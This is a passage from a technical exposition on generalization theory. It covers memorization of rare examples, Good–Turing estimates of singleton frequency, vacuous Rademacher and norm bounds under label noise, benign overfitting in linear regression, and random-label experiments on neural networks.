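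The sample doesn't show which singletons are outliers and which are atypical points, so an upper bound that doesn't use the frequencies must also be correct when every singleton is an outlier. Fitting singletons brings no improvement in that case, so Feldman concludes that such a bound cannot correctly guide the choice of k.

A calculation for one singleton seems to support this. If the repeats-only rule also stores that singleton's label, its training error falls by 1/(2n). The example's memorization score rises from 0 to 1/2, which raises the average score by 1/(2n). The sum of training error and stability therefore doesn't change. With any slack in the bound, such as a constant factor above 1 on the stability term, the bound is smaller if the rule doesn't fit the singleton.

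But this calculation treats the stored points as a fixed list, and the repeats-only rule's list changes with the sample. If a point occurs twice and one copy is removed, the remaining copy is a singleton, and the rule no longer stores its label. Stability measures what happens after retraining, so the calculation has to apply the rule again to the smaller sample. Feldman's paper omits this calculation for the example, but it takes only a few lines.

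| | Memorize-all | Repeats-only |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization score of an example seen once | 1/2 | 0 |
| Score of an example seen twice | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score of an example seen three or more times | 0 | 0 |
| Average score (stability) | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| Training error | 0% | 34.2% |
| Training error plus stability | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| True error | 34.2% | 43.4% |

Examples seen twice make up 18.4% of the sample, and half of that is the 9.2% in the right-hand column. The sum now equals each rule's true error, and so ranks the rules correctly, because the identity for the memorization score makes the sum equal to the leave-one-out error. With a fixed list, the repeats-only rule would have a stability of 0 and a sum of 34.2%, which is 9.2 points below its true error.

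A rule between the two could store all repeated points and store each singleton with probability q. Raising q by 0.1 lowers the training error by 3.4 points and raises the average score of the singletons by the same amount, as in the calculation for one singleton, so these changes cancel in the sum. But raising q also stabilizes the examples seen twice, because the rule is more likely to keep a label after losing one of its two copies. This lowers the sum by 0.9 points, exactly as much as the true error falls.

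### What points seen twice reveal

The points seen twice show how often singletons come up again. A held-out example matches a singleton in the rest of the sample exactly when it belongs to a pair, so the fraction of examples that belong to pairs estimates the total frequency of the singletons. This is a case of the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953. It gives the total frequency of the points seen k times as (k + 1)/n times the number of points seen k + 1 times.

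McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, prove that the estimate has almost no bias. For singletons, the proof compares two probabilities. A point with frequency p occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and exactly twice with probability n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²/2. Multiplying the first by p gives the point's expected contribution to the total frequency of the singletons, and this equals the second times 2(1 − p)/(n − 1). Adding up over all points gives

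E[frequency of singletons] = 2/(n − 1) × (E[number of points seen twice] − E[their total frequency])

The last term changes the result by at most 2/(n − 1), which is 0.004 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

In the two-frequency example, the estimate is 2 × 0.092, or 18.4%, which is the true total frequency of the singletons. Dividing by the number of singletons, 0.684n, gives an average frequency of 0.269/n. This is the value of τ₁ in Feldman's theorem, as expected, because Assylbekov and Takhanov showed that τ₁ is correct on average. A singleton's frequency in the sample, 1/n, is nearly four times this average.

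By the same estimate with k = 0, unseen points make up about the same share of new examples as singletons do of the sample. Both shares are 68.4% here, so the memorize-all rule's true error equals the repeats-only rule's training error.

The singletons can't be told apart individually, but the sample does show whether they matter as a group. Suppose the 25,000 atypical points were replaced with 250 common points that also account for half of new examples. Every singleton would then be an outlier, and fitting singletons would be useless. But a sample of 50,000 would usually contain no points seen exactly twice, whereas in the original example it contains about 4,600. A bound can depend on that count, so when many points appear exactly twice, it doesn't have to allow for the possibility that fitting singletons is useless.

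*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Good–Turing estimate is a leave-one-out estimate, so hypothesis stability guarantees its accuracy under every distribution, even when the frequencies are unknown. For the total frequency of the singletons, the paper's results limit the mean squared error to 9.5/n. With 50,000 examples, Chebyshev's inequality then puts the true value within 6.2 percentage points of the estimate with probability at least 95%. At that confidence level, an estimate of 18.4% means that singletons account for at least 12.2% of new examples, and that fitting them lowers the true error by at least 6.1 percentage points.

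Their theorem also applies directly to the leave-one-out errors of the two rules. With 50,000 examples, it limits the typical difference between each rule's leave-one-out error and its true error to about half a percentage point, while the two rules' errors differ by 9.2 points.

Earlier guarantees were weaker for singletons. McAllester and Schapire's interval widens only slowly as the required confidence rises, but for the total frequency of singletons it is plus or minus 49 percentage points at this sample size. Their separate upper limit for unseen points is much tighter, adding 4.1 percentage points to the estimate. Unseen points therefore account for at most 72.5% of new examples, and the memorize-all rule has a true error of at most 36.3%. The Rademacher bound for the same rule and sample is above 80%.

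McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, prove related results for histogram rules, which divide the inputs into cells and predict one label per cell. The memorize-all rule resembles a histogram rule with one point in each cell. McAllester and Ortiz needed new methods because the frequencies of the points vary so widely that Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities don't give good results.

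### Limits of the estimate

The pairs show how much the singletons matter in total but not which ones matter. In the example, 27% of the singletons provide nearly all of the benefit, yet every singleton gets the same estimated frequency of 0.269/n. Even a list of all the frequencies would not help without showing which frequency belongs to which point. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) compares estimators with an oracle that is given only such an unmatched list. The oracle has to treat points with equal counts alike, so it can't single out the atypical points either. The paper cites a proof by Orlitsky and Suresh that a version of the Good–Turing estimate comes close to this oracle as the sample grows.

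The estimate for an individual point is less dependable than the estimate of the total. Han and colleagues point out that the original formula assigns a frequency of zero to some points and does worse than the raw frequency for points seen many times. In practice, people smooth the counts and switch to raw frequencies above a threshold. Han and colleagues prove that one common version, which adds 1 to a count and switches at a threshold, can't approach the oracle at the best possible rate, whatever the threshold. Their own method, which first estimates the whole list of frequencies from the counts, achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors.

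Assylbekov and Takhanov's correction showed that τ₁ itself fails for some algorithms, and they also warn against using the empirical Good–Turing ratio in a bound for all algorithms without additional control. The comparison above avoids this problem because it estimates the total frequency of the singletons in the given sample, and each rule treats all of those singletons alike.

Another limit is that photographs and sentences seldom repeat exactly, so a real dataset may contain no pairs to count. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the probability that a new example is close to a value seen exactly k times, for any definition of closeness fixed in advance. The leave-one-out estimate works even when the neighborhoods overlap. For k = 1, its mean squared error is at most 23.7/n under every distribution, so with 50,000 examples the error is at most 9.7 percentage points with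 95% confidence. For k up to n/2, the worst-case mean squared error grows only with the square root of k. But the guarantee covers only the chance of landing near such a value, not whether a model's answer on a training example carries over to its neighbors.

### Predictors that generalize and also memorize

Feldman and colleagues study a more realistic rule, which trains an ordinary classifier and then stores the correct labels of the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. On unseen inputs, it uses the classifier's prediction instead of guessing. The rule's training error is always 0, and its true error is the total frequency of the unseen points that the classifier gets wrong.

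The error estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of singletons that the underlying classifier gets wrong. In the simplest case, the memorize-all rule, that classifier labels every point by a coin flip. It gets half of the singletons wrong, so the estimate is 34.2%. The estimate takes one training run to compute, whereas the leave-one-out error can take n runs.

If the underlying classifier comes from a class of VC dimension d, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times d·log(en/d)/n, for any distribution and any two-class labeling. The theorem doesn't include a value for the constant, so we can't use it to calculate a numerical bound for a particular sample size.

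The estimate can fail when the set of points the classifier gets wrong depends on the sample in a more complicated way. Feldman and colleagues construct a classifier that, on samples that pass a certain check, is wrong on exactly the points that occur once. Storing these exceptions gives a predictor that makes no errors. On a uniform distribution over n points, however, points that occur once make up about 37% of the sample, so the estimated error is about 37%. The underlying classifier's training error accurately estimates its true error here, so good generalization before memorizing is not enough to make the estimate reliable. The cause is similar to the mistake in the fixed-list calculation, because the set depends on how often each point occurs, but the estimate keeps the set fixed when it leaves an example out.

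### Ignoring the distribution or assuming it known

Feldman also explains why a standard kind of analysis, which gives a single guarantee for all distributions, misses the benefit of fitting singletons. Such a guarantee must hold for the uniform distribution over all the points in the example. With n = 50,000 there are about 1.25 billion points, and the sample contains at most 0.004% of them. Every algorithm then has an error of about 50% on random labels, so the guaranteed error can't be much below 50% for any rule, and the guarantee doesn't help choose between rules.

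The Good–Turing estimate also works for every distribution, but its value changes with the sample. A sample of 50,000 from the uniform distribution would contain about one pair, so the estimated error of the memorize-all rule would be close to 50%. The estimate for the two-frequency example is 34.2%, and both values are correct.

The other kind of analysis assumes that the algorithm knows the distribution of the inputs. Such an algorithm would store the labels of the atypical points and guess on the outliers, which make up half of the sample, so its training error would be 25%. Its true error would be only 1/(4n) above that of the memorize-all rule, or 0.0005 percentage points with 50,000 examples. Someone analyzing this algorithm would conclude that fitting the outliers is pointless.

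An algorithm without that knowledge can't copy the strategy. Feldman calculates that if it leaves half the sample unfitted, its true error is more than 13 points above the best achievable error. This figure assumes the algorithm mislabels every unfitted example, which adds 0.5n × 0.269/n, or 13.4 points. Flipping a coin on those examples would add 6.7 points.

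## Noisy labels and the distance to Bayes-optimal error

In the two-frequency example, the Rademacher bound for the memorize-all rule was 83.7%, while the rule's true error was 34.2%. Guessing has an error of 50%, so even a much tighter bound could easily have been vacuous. Random label noise causes the same difficulty by raising the error of every predictor, including the best one. Belkin, Ma and Mandal used noisy labels in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) to argue that existing bounds cannot explain why interpolating models predict well, and Belkin sharpened the argument in 2021.

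### How loose a bound can be before it is vacuous

Suppose each input in a two-class problem has a fixed label, and with probability q we replace each label with a fair coin flip. On average, half of the flips give the original label, so a fraction q/2 of the labels end up wrong. We randomize the labels of fresh examples in the same way, because a generalization bound covers only data from the same distribution as the training set.

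For any q below 1, the Bayes-optimal predictor still gives the original labels, and its error is q/2. An interpolating rule has zero training error, so its bound consists of the penalty alone. Its true error is at least q/2, so the penalty must be at least q/2 to be valid, and it must be below 1/2 to be informative. At q = 0.8, the penalty must therefore be between 40% and 50%, and any bound more than 1.25 times the true error is vacuous.

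For any interpolating rule, the permitted slack is the error of guessing divided by the rule's true error.

| Task | True error | Error of guessing | Permitted slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 80% of labels randomized | at least 40% | 50% | at most 1.25 |
| Two-frequency example, memorize-all rule | 34.2% | 50% | 1.46 |
| Ten classes, few errors | 5% | 90% | 18 |

The tight MNIST bound by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is 2.3%, about 1.6 times the test error of 1.4%. A bound with the same ratio would be vacuous in the first two rows.

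The limit is this strict only for rules that interpolate. Suppose the original labels follow a threshold on a line and q is again 0.8. The threshold with the fewest training mistakes has a training error of about 40%. With 50,000 examples, the Rademacher penalty adds 0.7 points for the class and 1.8 for the confidence term, giving an informative bound of about 42.5%. The training error already includes the effect of the noise, so the penalty only has to cover the small gap between training and test error.

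### The factor of two

When labels are pure coin flips, a class that fits every labeling has a Rademacher penalty of 100%, twice the actual generalization gap of 50 points. Feldman notes that this factor of two alone makes the bound vacuous in the two-frequency example, where the best achievable error is over 25%.

Removing the factor of two would not be enough to make the bound useful for noisy labels. A penalty that depends only on the class and the inputs is the same at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. At q = 1, every interpolating rule has a gap of 50 points, assuming fresh inputs rarely repeat training inputs. The penalty must therefore be at least 50 points for the bound to hold at q = 1, which makes the bound vacuous at every lower q too. Belkin similarly objects that the capacity term would have to depend "magically" on the noise level.

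In the two-frequency example, some inputs do repeat, and the tightest penalty for the memorize-all rule's class was 43.4%. That is within the permitted slack, but the tightest bound was the same for the repeats-only rule, which is less accurate.

In the ten-class row, a factor of two would be harmless, because a bound of 10% on an error of 5% is useful. But a hypothesis class that fits every labeling still gets a penalty of 100%, which is 20 times the true error. A bound that depends on the labels might be much tighter. Belkin therefore does not think that the ability of neural networks to fit random labels rules out data-dependent bounds. Such bounds can be informative for interpolating models if the Bayes-optimal error on real data is close to zero, but adding noise to the labels removes this possibility.

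Belkin allows one exception, a penalty that depends on the data in a more complicated way, for instance through cross-validation. The leave-one-out error is of this kind, and it did rank the two rules correctly in the two-frequency example. Belkin leaves open whether such a quantity counts as a useful generalization bound.

### Error that no algorithm can avoid

Many theorems bound the excess error over the best function in a class or over the Bayes-optimal predictor. When labels are noisy, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a sensible benchmark because its error includes the noise. In the two-frequency example, every label is fixed, so the Bayes-optimal error is 0, but the best achievable error is 34.2%.

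Any valid bound on excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor must therefore be at least 34.2 points in this example, even for the best algorithm. A bound that is too high by some factor multiplies those 34.2 points by the same factor.

Suppose a rule memorizes all points except a random tenth of the singletons, on which it guesses. Because singletons account for 18.4% of new examples, the rule's true error is 0.9 points above the best achievable, or 35.1%. A bound that is three times the true value would be 105% for the rule's excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor, but 2.8 points for its excess over the best achievable error. The second bound gives an upper limit of 37.0% on the true error.

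Feldman's analysis has this advantage because it measures excess error against the optimal algorithm. This requires knowing or estimating the best achievable error. In the previous section, McAllester and Schapire's limit on the share of unseen points provided such an estimate, but it applies to points that repeat exactly, not to photographs.

### Kernel machines on noisy data

The argument about noise would matter little if interpolating rules always did badly on noisy labels, since a bound near 50% would then be accurate. Belkin and colleagues tested this with kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. They used the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls smoothly with distance, and the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training input. If the training inputs are distinct, exactly one set of weights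 fits all the labels, and solving a linear system gives those weights. The resulting function has the smallest norm of any function in the kernel's function space that fits the data. The norm measures size and grows when a function has to change sharply between nearby points.

They first trained on six real datasets without added noise: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, two speech datasets and a collection of newsgroup posts. Stopping training before the model fitted the data exactly gave at most a modest improvement. On grayscale CIFAR-10, for example, the interpolating Gaussian machine had a test error of 51.6%, and stopping early lowered it to 50.7% at best.

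They then added noise to MNIST, to the speech dataset TIMIT and to two synthetic problems with 50 features, where the Bayes-optimal error is known. In one synthetic problem the classes overlap, and the Bayes-optimal error is 15.9% before any noise is added. As noise was added, the interpolating machine's error stayed within about 5 points of the Bayes-optimal error. With 80% of the labels randomized, the Bayes-optimal error rises to 43.2%, and the kernel machines still did better than guessing. An informative bound would have to lie between 43.2% and 50%.

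The table below gives test errors on MNIST with 15,000 training examples. Randomizing 10% of the labels makes 9% of them wrong, because a random digit matches the original label one time in ten.

| Method | No added noise | 10% of labels randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, interpolating | 2.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, interpolating | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 1-nearest neighbor, interpolating | 4.6% | 21.2% |
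| 5-nearest neighbor | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Lowest possible Bayes-optimal error | 0% | 9% |

Most of the errors in the right-hand column are disagreements with wrong test labels. If a model misclassifies a fraction e of the digits, its error on the noisy test set is 9% + 0.9e. For the Laplacian machine this gives e = 2.7%, barely above the 2.4% it had without noise, so fitting about 1,350 wrong labels exactly did almost no harm to its other predictions. The 1-nearest-neighbor rule also interpolates, but its e rises from 4.6% to 13.6%, so interpolation alone does not determine how much damage noise does.

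The two kernels also differ in how easily they fit random labels. On MNIST, the Laplacian machine needed 7 passes through the data to fit random labels and 4 to fit the real ones, while the Gaussian machine needed 873 and 20. Their test errors were similar, so how quickly a machine fit random labels was a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Why the norm does not help

The norm of a kernel machine depends on the labels, unlike the plain Rademacher complexity of all interpolating functions, so a bound based on the norm could in principle reflect label noise. A kernel machine is a linear function of a very large set of features, so the margin bound for linear functions applies. With these two kernels, every input has length 1 in that feature space, and an exact fit to labels of +1 and −1 gives every training example a margin of 1. The penalty is then at least 2‖f‖/√n, where ‖f‖ is the norm.

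A short calculation shows how noise affects it. The squared norm equals yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of training labels and K is the table of similarities between training inputs. If a fraction q of the labels is randomized, each label has a variance of q(2 − q) given its input. The average squared norm is therefore at least q(2 − q) times the sum of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. That sum is at least n, because the eigenvalues of K average 1 and so their reciprocals average at least 1. The typical penalty is thus at least about

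2√(q(2 − q))

This exceeds 50% once q is above 3.2%, or only 1.6% wrong labels, and no amount of data brings it back below 50%. At q = 80%, it is 196%.

Belkin and colleagues prove that for Gaussian kernels the norm grows even faster. If the Bayes-optimal error is above zero, then with high probability every function that fits all the training labels, with some minimum margin on a fixed share of them, has

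‖f‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d))

where d is the number of features and A and B are positive constants. The proof uses uniform convergence itself. A function that fits noisy labels has a training loss of zero but a true loss above zero, so its class must be rich enough to allow that gap, and its capacity must be proportional to n. The capacity of the functions with norm at most R grows only like (log R)^d, so R has to be nearly exponential in n. Most bounds for kernel machines grow like a power of the norm, so they go to infinity as data accumulates.

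With many features, however, the theorem gives only a weak lower limit on the norm at realistic sample sizes. At d = 50 and 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is only 1.24, and with A = B = 1 the limit would overtake n only at about 10¹²² examples. The measured norms are better evidence. In the synthetic problem with well-separated classes, randomizing 1% of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at about the Bayes-optimal level. On TIMIT, whose labels are already noisy, adding 10% noise hardly changed the norm. The norm therefore reflects whether the labels are noisy, but not how well the machine predicts.

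### Interpolating rules with guarantees

For a long time, the 1-nearest-neighbor rule was the only common interpolating method with a guarantee for noisy labels. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that its error in the limit of infinite data is at most 2R\*(1 − R\*), where R\* is the Bayes-optimal error. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs.

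With enough data, the nearest neighbor is so close that its label has the same probabilities as the new input's label. If the less likely label has probability r, two independent labels disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging over inputs gives an error rate of at most 2R\*(1 − R\*), because 2r(1 − r) is concave in r.

At q = 0.8, the 1-nearest-neighbor rule's error approaches 48%, barely better than a coin flip, while the Bayes-optimal error is 40%. The rule's error can also exceed its limit at finite sample sizes. On MNIST with 10% noise, it was 21.2%, more than twice the Bayes-optimal 9%, because 15,000 examples were not enough to classify all the clean digits correctly. The limit theorem does not help with the two-frequency example, because its points become rarer as n grows.

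Belkin describes two rules that do better. The first, simplicial interpolation, divides the space between the training inputs into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and interpolates linearly within each. If one corner of a simplex has a wrong label and the others are right, the prediction is wrong only in a smaller copy of the simplex around that corner. With d features, that copy takes up 1/2^d of the volume, which is 25% for two features and about 0.1% for ten. The rule's excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d as d grows, but for fixed d it does not vanish as data accumulates.

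The second rule is a vote among the k nearest neighbors, weighted by an inverse power of distance. The weight becomes infinite at a training input, so the rule fits every label exactly. A short distance away, however, the other neighbors outvote a wrong label. With suitable choices of k and the power, the rule's error approaches the Bayes-optimal error as n grows.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

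Unlike these local rules, the most widely used methods find their weights by optimization. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Overfitting is called benign when this vector's excess error over the best linear predictor goes to zero even though it fits all the noise.

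Suppose the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which determine the labels, and weakly in m other directions, each with variance s². Let the noise in the labels have variance σ². The solution uses the weak directions to fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained. When m is much larger than n, the squared length of the weights this requires is about the sum of the squared leftovers divided by ms². The shortest vector overall therefore keeps the leftovers small, so its weights on the strong directions are close to those of ordinary least squares. The remaining leftovers are mostly noise, with a sum of squares of about nσ². On a fresh input, the weak directions then add a squared error of about

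s² × nσ²/(ms²) = σ²n/m

If m is far larger than n, the solution spreads the noise so thinly that it hardly affects new predictions.

The general theorem replaces the two groups with the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the input covariance, which are the variances along the principal directions. It uses two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

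If m equal eigenvalues remain, both measures equal m. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constants, noise then adds an expected error of

σ² × (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so the formula also shows when overfitting is harmful. If k\* is at least a constant fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². Overfitting is benign if k\*/n, n/R_{k\*} and r₀/n all go to zero. The condition on r₀/n keeps the total variance small enough for the solution to recover the strong weights accurately.

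For example, with 50,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 50 million of variance one millionth, k\*/n is 0.0002 and n/R_{k\*} is 0.001, so the noise adds 0.12% of σ², ignoring constants. With only 100,000 weak directions, n/R_{k\*} would be 0.5.

The conditions for benign overfitting are restrictive when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. If the k-th eigenvalue of the covariance is proportional to 1/(k^α·ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. The eigenvalues must shrink slowly enough to spread the fitted noise over many low-variance directions, but just fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the number of features can grow faster than n, many more eigenvalue patterns allow benign overfitting, including a few large eigenvalues with all the others small and equal.

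A developer can't simply check the conditions for benign overfitting on the training data. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) observe that when overfitting is benign, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance are a very poor estimate of the true ones. They also prove that bounds computed only from the learned model, the sample size and the confidence level must sometimes be loose.

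When overfitting is benign in linear regression, fitting a wrong label does no harm because it barely changes the predictions on new inputs. In Feldman's account of memorization, by contrast, fitting a rare example helps because it does change the predictions on new inputs from the same subpopulation. Both effects may occur in one model, but not for the same fitted example.

### Fitting more closely than the noise

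Bartlett and colleagues show that interpolation can be harmless. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, ask when a model must fit the data almost exactly to predict as well as possible. They study linear regression with more features than examples, where the true weights are random and their squared length is about 1. The true weights have a training error of σ², the variance of the noise. The best predictor learnable from the data has a much lower training error, of order σ⁴ when σ² is small. A model that stops at σ² therefore predicts worse than one that fits part of the noise. Above a certain training error, a model's excess prediction error grows at least in proportion to its training error.

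When n is large, the features are uncorrelated, and there are twice as many features as examples, their formulas give these squared errors. The prediction errors exclude the noise in the fresh label, so they are excess errors over the Bayes-optimal predictor.

| | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the best predictor | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Prediction error of the best predictor | 0.574 | 0.510 |
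| Added error if the training error is σ² | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| Added error from the shortest interpolating vector | 0.026 | 0.0004 |

The best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty matched to the noise, so exact interpolation is never quite optimal when there is noise. At the higher noise level, interpolation does worse than the best model whose training error stops at σ². At the lower level, stopping at σ² gives about four times the excess error of interpolating.

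The shortest interpolating vector has an excess error of at least 0.5 over the Bayes-optimal predictor, so overfitting is not benign here in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues. No method can avoid this 0.5, because with half as many examples as features, the data contain no information about half of the directions in which the weights can vary. At low noise, the error of interpolation is close to the lowest error any method can achieve from these data.

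The result covers all predictors that are linear in the labels, and nearly all predictors of any kind if the weights and noise are Gaussian. It extends to correlated features, but the guarantee weakens as the feature variances become more unequal. Cheng and colleagues leave classification open. They also point out that datasets such as ImageNet exclude many images on which the annotators disagreed. Such benchmarks may therefore have little label noise, which favors interpolation and allows a looser bound to still be informative.

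### Other norms

Most of this theory concerns the interpolating weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm, but some optimizers can favor other solutions. In some settings, Adam selects the interpolating vector whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the theory to such solutions without assuming Gaussian inputs, which earlier results for other norms required.

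They measure a weight vector by its ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights. This is the sum of absolute weights for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute weight in the limit p = ∞. For every p above 1, they prove that overfitting is benign under suitable conditions on the weak directions. For p = 2, the conditions require n to be much smaller than m and much larger than ms², which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For p = ∞, they instead require n to be much larger than m²s². The 50 million weak directions with variance one millionth easily satisfy the condition for p = 2, since ms² is 50, but fail the condition for p = ∞, since m²s² is 2.5 billion. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not prove that overfitting is harmful.

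As p approaches 1, the required number of weak directions grows quickly. For p = 1.5 it must be much larger than n^1.5, which is about 11 million for 50,000 examples. At p = 1 the guarantee fails. If each feature is a random sign times a constant, there are problems in which the excess error grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. Earlier work proved that overfitting can be benign for p = 1 with Gaussian inputs, so whether it is benign can depend on the shape of the input distribution.

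## The bounds computed for neural networks

The guarantees for benign overfitting cover linear models, where theorists can analyze the trained weights directly. For neural networks, researchers have mostly had to train models and measure them. The best-known experiment closely follows the definition of empirical Rademacher complexity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary networks on standard image datasets with random labels.

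### Training on random labels

They trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They also trained two plain feedforward networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. They used the same learning rates and other settings for random labels as for real ones. The table shows results without regularization.

| Network | Weights | Test error, real labels | Training error, random labels |
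|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.6 million | 14.3% | 0% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1.6 million | 18.0% | 0% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 23.9% | 0.18% |
| Feedforward, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 47.6% | 0% |
| Feedforward, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 49.5% | 0.66% |

After training on random labels, every network had a test error of about 90%, the same as guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. The networks could also fit images of random noise.

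On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.2% with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Regularization therefore left most of the capacity in place. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. A better optimizer might have succeeded, so this failure does not prove that the network's complexity was low.

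Rademacher complexity uses two labels instead of ten, but Zhang and colleagues expect the networks to fit random labels in two-class versions of these tasks too. They conclude that the complexity is close to 1. Even if a network got 0.66% of random two-class labels wrong, as the one-layer network did with ten classes, the complexity would be at least 0.987. Adding the confidence term of 1.8 points gives an upper bound of 100.5% on the true error. All five networks get about the same bound, although their test errors range from 14% to 50%.

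Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew. The images and the architecture stayed the same, so the Rademacher complexity did too.

They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d features. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at n different points. Each of the network's n hidden units is zero up to its own threshold and rises beyond it, with one threshold just below each point. Only the first unit is active at the first point, only the first two at the second, and so on, so one can set the output weights one at a time, matching one more label at each step.

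For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, the theorem's construction uses 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the table. But it also uses 50,000 hidden units, while that network has 512, so the theorem alone does not show that the network can fit random labels.

Uniform stability also gives no useful bound for these networks, or for any rule that interpolates whatever labels it is given. Weaker kinds of stability do depend on the data, but Zhang and colleagues note that they have been hard to use.

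### What the experiment leaves open

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses random labels to show that the networks training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the generalization gap would be small for every labeling. With random labels, the true error is 90%, so the training error would also have to be high, but it is close to zero.

This argument applies to the class of all functions that training can reach under any labels. With real labels, training may reach only a small part of that class, and a bound for this part could be much lower. But this part depends on the training data, and the ordinary Rademacher bound requires a class fixed in advance.

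Leroux, Marcus and Roger describe a bound by Dupuis and colleagues that allows the hypothesis class to depend on the data. It combines the Rademacher complexity of the set of weights visited in training with a penalty that grows with the set's dependence on the training sample. With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and the best choice of a free parameter in the bound, the penalty is 1.6 percentage points if the set is independent of the sample, 30 points if the dependence is 1,000 nats (about 0.03 bits per example), and 95 points if it is 10,000 nats. Nobody can compute the dependence for practical optimizers, so some recent work instead assumes that the whole training path is stable.

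### Norm and margin bounds

Another way to get a smaller class is to measure the size of the trained weights and consider only networks whose weights are no larger. This extends the margin bound for linear functions, 2BR/(γ√n). Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The whole network can stretch distances by at most the product of these norms, so norm bounds for networks usually contain a product over layers.

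Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, trace how these bounds improved. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a limit on Rademacher complexity proportional to

2^L × (product of the layers' Frobenius norms) / √n

Here L is the number of layers, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. In 2017, Golowich and colleagues replaced 2^L with √L. For ten layers, this lowers the factor from 1,024 to 3.2. Bartlett and colleagues used the product of the layers' spectral norms, which are never larger than their Frobenius norms, together with a term for how far the weights are from fixed reference values, such as their random starting values.

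The product of the layer norms can still be enormous. If ten layers each have a norm of 3, the product is 59,049, and dividing by √50,000 gives 264, or 26,400%.

The Frobenius version is looser for convolutional networks, because they apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. The weight matrix contains a copy of the filter for each position, so with 100 positions its norm is 10 times the filter's. Over ten such layers, the product of the matrix norms is 10 billion times the product of the filter norms. Galanti and colleagues prove a bound that uses the filter norms, and they describe it as "almost non-vacuous" on simple classification problems, for networks trained with weight decay and a squared-error loss.

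*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a classical bound that grows like Lh/√n for a network with L layers of h units. Ignoring constants, this is about 2,100% for five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, and it falls below 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only with more than 32 million images. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the norm bounds for ordinary trained networks are also too large at realistic dataset sizes.

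A norm can also be a poor guide to which model is better. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested how norm bounds change as the training set grows. They trained the network with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

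The test error fell in proportion to 1/n^0.43, where n is the number of training examples, while the bounds by Neyshabur et al. and Bartlett et al. grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error is therefore about 2.7 times lower, but the bounds are at least about 4.8 times higher.

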